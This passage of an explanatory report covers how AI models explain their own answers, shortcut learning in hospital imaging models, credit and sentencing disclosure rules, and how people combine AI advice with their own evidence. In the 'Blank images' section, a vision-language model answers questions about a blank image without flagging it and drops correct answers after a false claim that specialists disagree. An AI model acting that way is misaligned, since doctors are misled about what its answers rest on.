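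The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations worked better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. With Claude models, the gain was 30.2% from their own explanations and 28.0% from other models'. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, and the difference is too consistent to be chance. But the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what a reader learns from an explanation seems to be how a competent model would justify that answer, and only a little is specific to the model that gave it.

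*Walk the Talk?* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are less opposed than their titles suggest. In both, explanations are informative on average and sometimes badly wrong, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety is critical. Their predictors were also models, so the gains don't show that a doctor would predict any better. (A later section covers the effects of explanations on people.)

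A doctor could instead ask the model what would have changed its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models for the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a particular wrong option correct. Each model then answered its altered question. In one success, the question asked for a heparin dose for a 50 kg patient. The model doubled the weight, and its answer doubled from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same.

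Of 900 attempts, 228 (25%) succeeded. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87% of the original questions correctly but succeeded in only 63% of its attempts. These success rates may understate the models' ability, because some attempts failed because of formatting and some questions may have no small change that leads to the chosen option. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, judged whether most of the changes were realistic, including many of its own, and no clinician checked its judgments.

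### Whether models look inward

A model could describe itself correctly without examining itself, just as a colleague can often guess why a doctor ordered a scan. *Looking Inward* (2024) therefore defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that nobody could derive from the training data alone. The study found evidence of introspection on simple tasks, but models struggled to predict their own behaviour when the output was long, such as a story.

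Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence for introspection is weaker than it looks. They set two conditions for introspection. The model must have privileged access, meaning its report depends on its internal states and not only on cues in the input. This is not enough by itself, since a thermostat's reading also depends on its internal state, and a thermostat does not introspect. The model must also represent those states as its own, for example by registering that an answer was a guess.

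One experiment they re-examined, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, comes close to asking a model whether it relied on its prior or on the evidence. The prompts contradicted something the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon's group measured how strongly the model's internal states favoured the stored answer and the one in the prompt, and sorted each measurement into three levels. They then showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the level for new cases. Its accuracy was between 42% and 54%, depending on the model and the measurement.

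Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the initial encodings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers matched or beat the model on every measurement without seeing the rest of the prompt or anything the model computed from it, so the model may have relied on something as simple as how well known the names are.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activations and asked whether it noticed anything, which some models did. The re-examination added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with the concept, but its activations were left alone. Open models that had passed the original test often reported an inserted thought in this condition too, so they may have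 been detecting only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models from the original experiment.

This criticism applies less strongly to Plunkett and colleagues' results. Singh and colleagues accept that random preference weights rule out guessing from the input, but point out that a model may be repeating a description of its preferences that it stored during training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the same results as partly introspective. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, although the ability does not transfer easily between models or tasks.

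### Training models to explain themselves

Developers may be able to train models to describe themselves accurately if they don't do so by default. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". They recorded its answers with and without the hint, then trained it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what.

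On new questions, the trained model got both parts right 83% of the time. Without this training, it did so 9% of the time, mainly because it rarely predicted any change, even though the hint made a difference in about half of the cases. A Llama model of similar size, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, scored 58%. The model's advantage in explaining itself was much larger here than in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the researchers had trained it for exactly this task.

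Li and colleagues had to run counterfactual tests to produce the training data, so the trained model's reports quickly approximate a test that a hospital could run itself. The researchers recommend checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

How a model arrives at an account of its reasons matters in unusual cases, though it may not matter to a hospital when the account is right. A model may assume it used the scan because answers to such questions usually depend on one. If it reports that assumption as fact, it will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the scan fails to upload.

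### Blank images

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a leading vision-language model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, once with the correct image and once with a blank white one. The prompt allowed the model to decline if it couldn't interpret the image.

On 35 of the 60 questions, the model pointed out that the image was missing. It answered 29 of those anyway and declined the other six. It answered the remaining 25 without mentioning the problem. A doctor who read one of the 29 warnings would know not to treat the answer as a reading of the image, so the model's commentary has some value. But almost half of the 54 answers came with no warning, so a doctor could not infer from the lack of a warning that the model had seen an image.

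The researchers also tested whether the model held its answers more firmly when it had the image. If it did, a doctor could expose an unsupported answer by challenging it. In one challenge, the researchers asked, "Are you sure about this answer? Reconsider carefully." In the other, they falsely claimed that three specialists agreed on a different answer.

| Challenge | Answers that changed, real image | Answers that changed, blank image |
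|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

Felizzi and colleagues conclude that neither how firmly the model held to an answer nor its commentary distinguishes answers grounded in the image from those that are not. Under the milder challenge, answers based on the real image were, if anything, less stable than the others.

Challenging the model also led it to abandon correct answers. The researchers repeated each challenge for ten turns. On the 38 questions that the model had previously answered correctly both with and without the image, 100 answers had changed by the end, 99 of them from correct to wrong.

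On one question about a heart tracing, the model first reported that the image was blank. When asked whether it was sure, it reported seeing an irregular rhythm. Two turns later it wrote that the image did seem empty, then gave yet another answer.

The study used only 60 questions from one exam, mostly with one model, and a second model answered only some of them. The results don't show that the model was equally firm in the two conditions. With the false specialists, answers to blank images could still be up to about 10 points more likely to change. The model had previously answered only four of the questions correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. For most of the others, the written case history was enough, so an answer that ignored the image could still rest on evidence about the patient.

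### Asking for the share due to the base rate

None of these experiments asked a model how much of its answer came from a base rate. A limited search found no study that did so and checked the reply against a known correct value.

Some studies come close to testing whether a model can accurately report how much it relied on its prior. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) has a model divide 100 points among the economic topics that matter for its reading of a news story, and compares the result with the model's internal activity. But all the points go to topics, so the model cannot report what it expected before it read the story. Jhang had models write down a prior and a shift, but scored the accuracy of their final estimates. Igoe and colleagues point out that a stated probability doesn't show whether a model used the evidence or relied on its prior, but they measured the prior themselves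 and did not ask the model how much the prior contributed to its answer.

The method in *Walk the Talk?* removes concepts from a question one at a time, so it can't isolate the learned prior by itself.

The question also needs better wording, because "the share due to the base rate" often has no correct value. Patient A's base rate contributes −6.0 decibans and the test result contributes +9.5. These contributions have opposite signs, so no percentage split describes them, and a model's claim that its answer was 30% base rate and 70% test result could not be checked.

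A better question to ask the model is what it would have answered without the test result. Researchers could compare its prediction, say 20%, with its actual answer when they delete the result. They would have to decide whether to tell the model about the deletion, since Asadi and colleagues found that this affects how models answer.

Plunkett and colleagues' design would suit this experiment well. Researchers could invent diseases, train a model on cases with randomly chosen base rates and test strengths, confirm that it had learned them, and then ask it to report both. Until someone does this, a hospital that wants to know how much the test result contributed to the recommendation should run the model with and without it rather than rely on the model's own account.

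## Hospital models, credit scores and sentencing tools in use

Patients, borrowers and defendants can rarely run a model with and without part of the evidence, so they depend on what hospitals, lenders and courts find out and disclose. Studies of hospital archives show how a model can learn base rates from medical images, and legal records show what people must be told about a score. Neither shows whether disclosure improves decisions, because nobody compared similar cases with and without disclosure.

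### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

The best-known hospital studies date from 2018 and 2019 and used convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers. Researchers built these models for study rather than for treating patients, but trained them on ordinary hospital records.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Learning that an X-ray came from Mount Sinai rather than NIH therefore raises the log-odds of pneumonia by 16 decibans, more than the 9.5 from Patient A's test.

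The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On a mixture of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861. The ranking scored well because 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH.

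A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the mixture, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on that hospital's X-rays, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Pooling the data produced a much higher score on the mixture without making the network better at telling ill patients from healthy ones in the same hospital, which is what a doctor at either place would need.

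To test whether the difference in base rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
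| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, and tended to do worse on those from Indiana, as the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia. When pneumonia rates were balanced across the training hospitals, the two figures almost matched. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is large in every unbalanced set.

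A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Training a model for one hospital would not remove the problem. A network also identified, without error, whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward, where 41.1% of patients had pneumonia, or from the emergency department, where 32.8% did. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored one department's images with the colours inverted.

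Using the ward to choose a base rate is not necessarily a mistake, but the rate the network learned may be wrong at another hospital. Even at Mount Sinai, that rate reflected how radiologists wrote as well as how many patients were ill. The 34.2% was partly a result of labelling software that counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used.

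### Hip fractures and the process of care

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect within one health system, Mount Sinai. They had 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of them with a fracture, along with five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about the process of care, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Neural networks could predict all 19 facts from the image better than chance, and they identified the scanner model almost perfectly.

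The fracture model had an AUC of 0.78. Facts about the process of care that were known when the X-ray was taken predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89, without using any image.

The researchers then retested the fracture model on smaller sets of X-rays. Each set contained the same 207 images with a fracture and about as many without one. The sets differed in how closely the patients without a fracture resembled those with one.

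| How the researchers chose X-rays without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient facts | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient facts and process of care | 0.52 |

In the last set, fractures were about equally common on every scanner and among every kind of patient, so recognizing the scanner or the patient's age no longer helped, and the model did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned who tends to have a fracture and how hospitals treat them, but almost nothing about what a fracture looks like. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

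Some of the information the model used was evidence about the individual patient rather than a base rate in the ordinary sense. A priority order, for instance, often means that a doctor has examined the patient and is worried. But that evidence came from the doctor, who would gain nothing from seeing it presented as a finding from the X-ray.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated this risk with a formula that combined the image score with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the facts together. AUC measures only how well a method ranks patients, so the small difference doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate. Correlation neglect can make them far too extreme while barely changing the ranking.

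The model's design also made it weak. Its training data included only 572 X-rays with a fracture, and the researchers shrank the images and retrained only its final step. A stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99 both before and after the same matching. That model had more examples and zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution. This test was less demanding because the researchers had fewer recorded facts to match on, but it shows that image models don't have to depend on the process of care.

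### What later hospital studies found

Researchers have since found similar shortcuts elsewhere. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites COVID-19 models that relied on irrelevant features of chest X-rays, and tissue-slide models whose accuracy was overestimated because the same hospitals supplied the training and test slides. It also cites work showing that a model can encode a fact without relying on it. The networks' ability to identify the scanner was therefore only a reason to suspect a shortcut, and the matched test sets provided the stronger evidence.

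Models can also learn shortcuts from evidence of treatment. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to breathing tubes and chest drains, which indicate severe illness, and to pacemakers, which indicate chronic heart disease. Masking parts of the image does not always expose these shortcuts. In *Mask of Truth*, masking revealed clear signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but accuracy on masked eye photographs revealed no such signs for glaucoma, where a model may look at the right region but use the wrong feature.

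*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six recent models, found that all six did worse on outside data, though mostly only slightly. Differences in base rates are only one possible cause.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, 2025) came closer to separating the prior from the image. They used discharge summaries written before each X-ray to estimate how likely each finding was, then grouped patients by that estimate. Models tended to be less accurate among patients whose notes already made the finding likely, which a single accuracy figure for all patients doesn't show. A hospital with old notes on file could run the same check on its own model.

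### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have had to explain their decisions for much longer than hospitals have. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, does not let a lender say only that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or the lender's internal standards, according to the text quoted in *Reg B Adverse Action*, a thread on a bankers' forum.

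The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be the principal ones and must concern factors that the lender actually scored. A lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it sounds odd, so it may have to cite the age of the applicant's car. But it need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

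A credit score adds up many factors, so the lender needs a way to pick the principal ones. The commentary describes two methods. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scores 140.

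| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 60 | 20 | 55 | 15 |
| Credit use | 35 | 42 | 7 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 38 | 18 | 25 | 5 |
| Income | 45 | 42 | −3 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 42 | 190 | 50 |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite payment history and length of credit history under the first method, and credit use and payment history under the second. The applicant, the score and the decision are the same. People who only just pass tend to use a lot of their credit, so this applicant's heavy use does not stand out among them. (The choice of baseline has the same effect on Shapley values.)

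The commentary permits either method, or any other that produces substantially similar results. It doesn't require the lender to name the comparison group, so the applicant can't tell which one the lender used. An applicant who receives the first letter might conclude that only time will help, while one who receives the second might pay down a credit card. For someone who wants to qualify, a comparison with applicants who barely passed seems more useful.

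Neither letter contains a base rate. Suppose the pass mark was 130 last year, and the lender raised it to 180 because more borrowers of every kind were defaulting. This applicant would have been accepted last year with the same file, so the rejection is due to the change in the base rate. The letter would still list payment history and credit use, because the rule allows only reasons about the applicant's own factors. It would mislead the applicant about why the answer changed, even though it accurately lists where they scored poorly.

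### Where the credit rule stands

The two methods were still in the official commentary in August 2026, but the CFPB has withdrawn guidance on applying the rule to AI. In a release about that guidance, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists its 2022 circular on the subject as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the agency withdrew 67 documents that day because it no longer wanted to issue guidance of this kind, without disputing their contents. The act and the regulation still apply, but lenders have less official help in applying them to opaque models.

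The CFPB then amended Regulation B. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes. In the new rule, the CFPB asserts that the act does not cover practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. The rule also weakens the ban on discouraging applicants and nearly ends lenders' special programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons.

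The first change affects the use of group base rates. A factor such as a postcode may look neutral while tracking the default rate of a racial group, and a rejected applicant now has less chance of challenging it under federal rules. The changes may not last, however. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an NCLC press release, announced a lawsuit against all three on October 29, 2026. The NCLC represents the plaintiffs, so it is not a neutral source on the merits.

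*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must also disclose that they used AI, show rejected customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. This should help an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. It is less clear that it will help an applicant whose file is correct if the bank compared them with an unsuitable population.

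### State v. Loomis

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. On scales of 1 to 10, Loomis scored high for the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent crime.

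The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk scores. The court sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate because the developer kept the method secret, that the scores described a group when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that they took sex into account. An expert witness for Loomis added that the reference class had not been disclosed, so the judge did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

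The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that the scores rested mainly on criminal history, and that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report. He could correct a wrong number of arrests this way, but he couldn't find out how much each arrest had counted toward his scores.

The court largely accepted Loomis's description of the tool's use of group data. It quoted the developer's guide, which states that risk assessment predicts the behaviour of groups, not individuals. It also cited the state's warning that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with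 such tools in about 10% of cases.

The court concluded that a sentence based decisively on COMPAS might not be individualized enough, but that a judge who considers the score alongside other factors has more information and can reject the score when it doesn't fit the defendant. This is a reasonable view of how to use a base rate, provided the judge has some way to recognize a poor fit.

The parties disagreed about whether COMPAS used sex as evidence about a defendant or to choose the population for comparison. Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that everyone got the same assessment, and that COMPAS then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not decide who was right, because it found that either use of sex made the scores more accurate.

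A judge would have good reason to want to know how COMPAS accounts for sex. If it ranks men only against men and women only against women, a man and a woman who both score 8 are riskier than most people of their own sex, but the man is probably more likely to reoffend, because men reoffend more often. If sex is instead an input to a common scale, the same score could mean the same risk for both.

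### The Loomis warning and its critics

The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether a defendant can live safely under supervision, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must carry a written warning, which should include five points:

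- The developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it against a Wisconsin population.
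- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions by the Department of Corrections, not for sentencing.

Loomis's sentence stood. The original judge had since explained that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicted that the warning would not work. The warning gives judges a reason to be sceptical without indicating how sceptical to be. It says that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but not that one analysis, which the developer disputes, found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white defendants. Judges also can't examine a secret method, and according to the comment they will probably anchor on the number anyway, especially while professional bodies and some states encourage them to use such tools. The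 comment favoured having courts exclude secret methods, or limit the tools until more studies exist.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS. She wanted sentencing judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the individual defendant. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could obey the limits, because a high score will make a minimum sentence less likely, all else being equal.

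Another weakness of the sentence about group data is that it applies to every probability, even one based on a blood test. No test could identify Patient A as "a particular ill individual" in the sense the warning seems to require. A judge who took it literally would have to ignore all statistical evidence, and one who didn't would have no guidance on how much to discount the score.

The point about the national sample is more useful because it identifies the population and a specific doubt about it. A few more facts could help a judge further, such as how many people with the same score reoffended, over what period and in which state, and which of the defendant's answers raised the score most. The court did not require any of these, and the developer's secrecy would have prevented the disclosure of some. A later section describes an experiment that tested whether even the existing warning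 changes decisions.

### Explanations under European Union law

The European Union's main rules on explanation don't depend on a comparison group. Its General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too weak.

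The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

That is a counterfactual test used as an explanation. The applicant in the credit example needed 40 more points, so the lender could explain that a payment-history score of 80 instead of 40 would have been enough, as would a credit-use score of 75 instead of 35. A useful letter would translate these scores into missed payments and card balances. Both statements are true whichever group the lender has in mind, and the applicant could check them if the lender offered a way to rerun the score. The lender still chooses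 which changes to mention, and an explanation that varies only the applicant's data would not show that the pass mark had risen because of other people's defaults.

The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In the Wisconsin case, by contrast, neither Loomis nor the judge learned how COMPAS weighed the factors.

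Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to a clear explanation from whoever used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This includes most systems that assess people's credit. However, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so credit applicants may still have to rely mainly on the data protection rules.

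The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the act's requirements for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. The proposal did not name Article 86, but it covered the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, and the right in Article 86 is hard to use until those apply. Even then, the article does not expressly require anyone to state a base rate or the population it came from.

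## How people combine AI advice with what they already know

A doctor who gets only a probability from an AI still has to combine it with evidence from the examination and the patient's history. To do this correctly, the doctor needs to know which base rate and which evidence the AI's figure already includes.

### Counting the base rate twice

Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A doctor examines a patient and finds a sign that is 9 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, so the doctor's estimate rises to 50%. An AI also starts from 10%, finds evidence in the patient's scan with a likelihood ratio of 9, and reports 50%. If the sign and the scan evidence are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it, the correct odds are 1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or a probability of 90%.

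Now suppose the doctor multiplies the AI's posterior odds into their own. Both are 1, so the result is 1 × 1 = 1, or 50%. Each posterior already includes the base rate, so the rarity of the disease counts twice. The AI's report appears to add nothing, although it should have nearly settled the question. (A doctor who averages the two figures also ends up at 50%.)

The error pulls the answer towards the outcome with the higher base rate, so the estimated probability is too low for a rare condition and too high for a common one.

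| Base rate | Likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence | Doctor alone | AI alone | Multiplying the posterior odds | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 9 | 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The error can be enormous when a disease is very rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of being ill, and a patient with two independent flags has an 83.1% chance. A doctor who instead multiplied the odds from the two 6.5% estimates would get 0.5%.

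The AI could prevent this error by reporting its likelihood ratio of 9, which the doctor can multiply in directly. It could also report its posterior together with the base rate it started from, and the doctor could then calculate

correct odds = doctor's odds × AI's odds / odds of the shared base rate

This has to be the base rate the model used. If the developer had trained the model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, its 50% would mean that the scan contributed nothing, and the doctor should stay at 50%. The correct final answer can therefore be 90% or 50% for the same report, depending on the model's base rate, which the doctor doesn't have.

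A likelihood ratio alone is not enough if the doctor found the sign on the same scan. The doctor and the AI may then have only one piece of evidence between them, in which case the correct answer is 50%. A doctor who multiplies in the AI's likelihood ratio of 9 counts the same evidence twice and gets 90%, an error called correlation neglect. To prevent both errors, the AI would have to report how strong its evidence is and where it comes from.

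### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how experts handle evidence they share with an AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

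The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each finding. The radiologists also gave probabilities, which the researchers compared with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. In two of the experiment's three designs, 68 radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI. For 33 of them, at least two weeks passed between assessments of the same patient, so that they would be unlikely to remember the earlier prediction.

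The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

The effects varied widely around the average. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a finding below 20%, and did harm when they put it in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that a finding was absent. A perfect Bayesian would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because they would ignore advice that added nothing.

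To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the radiologists' estimates:

log-odds with AI = b × AI's weight of evidence + d × radiologist's own log-odds

For a perfect Bayesian, both b and d are 1, and the AI's weight of evidence is only what its prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26, d was 0.87, and the AI's weight of evidence was calculated as if the radiologist had not seen the X-ray. The radiologists therefore seem to have given the AI too little weight and wrongly treated its evidence as independent of their own.

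Underweighting AI advice can't by itself explain why the advice did harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people give their own information full weight and only underweight what the AI adds, the advice never makes their decisions worse on average. People's estimates then move in the right direction but not far enough, so if the advice changes a decision, a perfect Bayesian would have made the same change.

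Ignoring shared evidence can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and a radiologist estimates 50% from an X-ray while the AI estimates 30% from the same X-ray. Compared with the base rate, 30% is evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence raises the estimate from 50% to 79%. But a lower estimate from a competent second reading of the same X-ray is usually a reason to go down. In the experiment, radiologists did tend to raise their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where a perfect Bayesian would have lowered them on average.

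The researchers sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect the estimate, then measured how the AI's predictions changed the average error.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

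The gains and losses cancel almost exactly when weighted by their shares. This would explain how an accurate AI can change many estimates without improving the average. The fitted model predicts the correct direction of change in all three rows, but it predicts an improvement of only 3 points in the first row, so it does not fully explain what the radiologists did.

The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had seen 50 examples of its output beforehand. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Yet they seem to have treated its evidence as independent of their own reading of the image. Perhaps it is hard to judge how much of the information in a single number one already has.

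The evidence has some weaknesses. The five experts could be wrong, although the main results held under several other definitions of a correct answer. The researchers had not registered the comparison of models in advance. The classifier dates from 2019, so the experiment is better evidence about radiologists than about current AI.

The experiment also can't show whether radiologists count the base rate twice. The statistical model subtracts the base rate from the AI's prediction before estimating how much weight the radiologists gave it. For any one finding, counting the base rate twice would shift all the radiologists' estimates by a fixed amount, which the model's constant term would absorb.

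Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, a hospital should usually leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. This follows from their results, but better advice might also reduce the errors, and they did not test whether it would.

### When a more accurate AI makes a person less accurate

Amin and colleagues express the effect of AI advice as the value of what it adds to a person's knowledge minus the loss from the person's mistakes in using it. Advice does harm when the loss is larger. Both the value and the loss depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

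In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers apply this idea to yes-or-no decisions. The person and the AI each see part of a pool of equally informative cues. A person with correlation neglect multiplies the AI's weight of evidence by their trust in the AI, where 1 is full trust, and adds the result to their own weight of evidence.

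The model's formula gives the results below for a person who is right 76% of the time without the AI, trusts it fully, and already has 90% of its cues.

| AI's cues, relative to the person's | Accuracy of AI alone | Accuracy of person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.8% | 75.4% |
| 30% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 80% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 76.6% |

From the first row to the second, the AI becomes more accurate and the person becomes less accurate. This happens because the person counts shared cues twice. If a person has ten cues and the AI has three, nearly all of which the person also has, adding the AI's evidence gives the shared cues too much weight relative to the person's other cues. An AI with only one cue distorts the weights less. If the AI has all ten, every cue is counted twice, so their relative weights are correct again.

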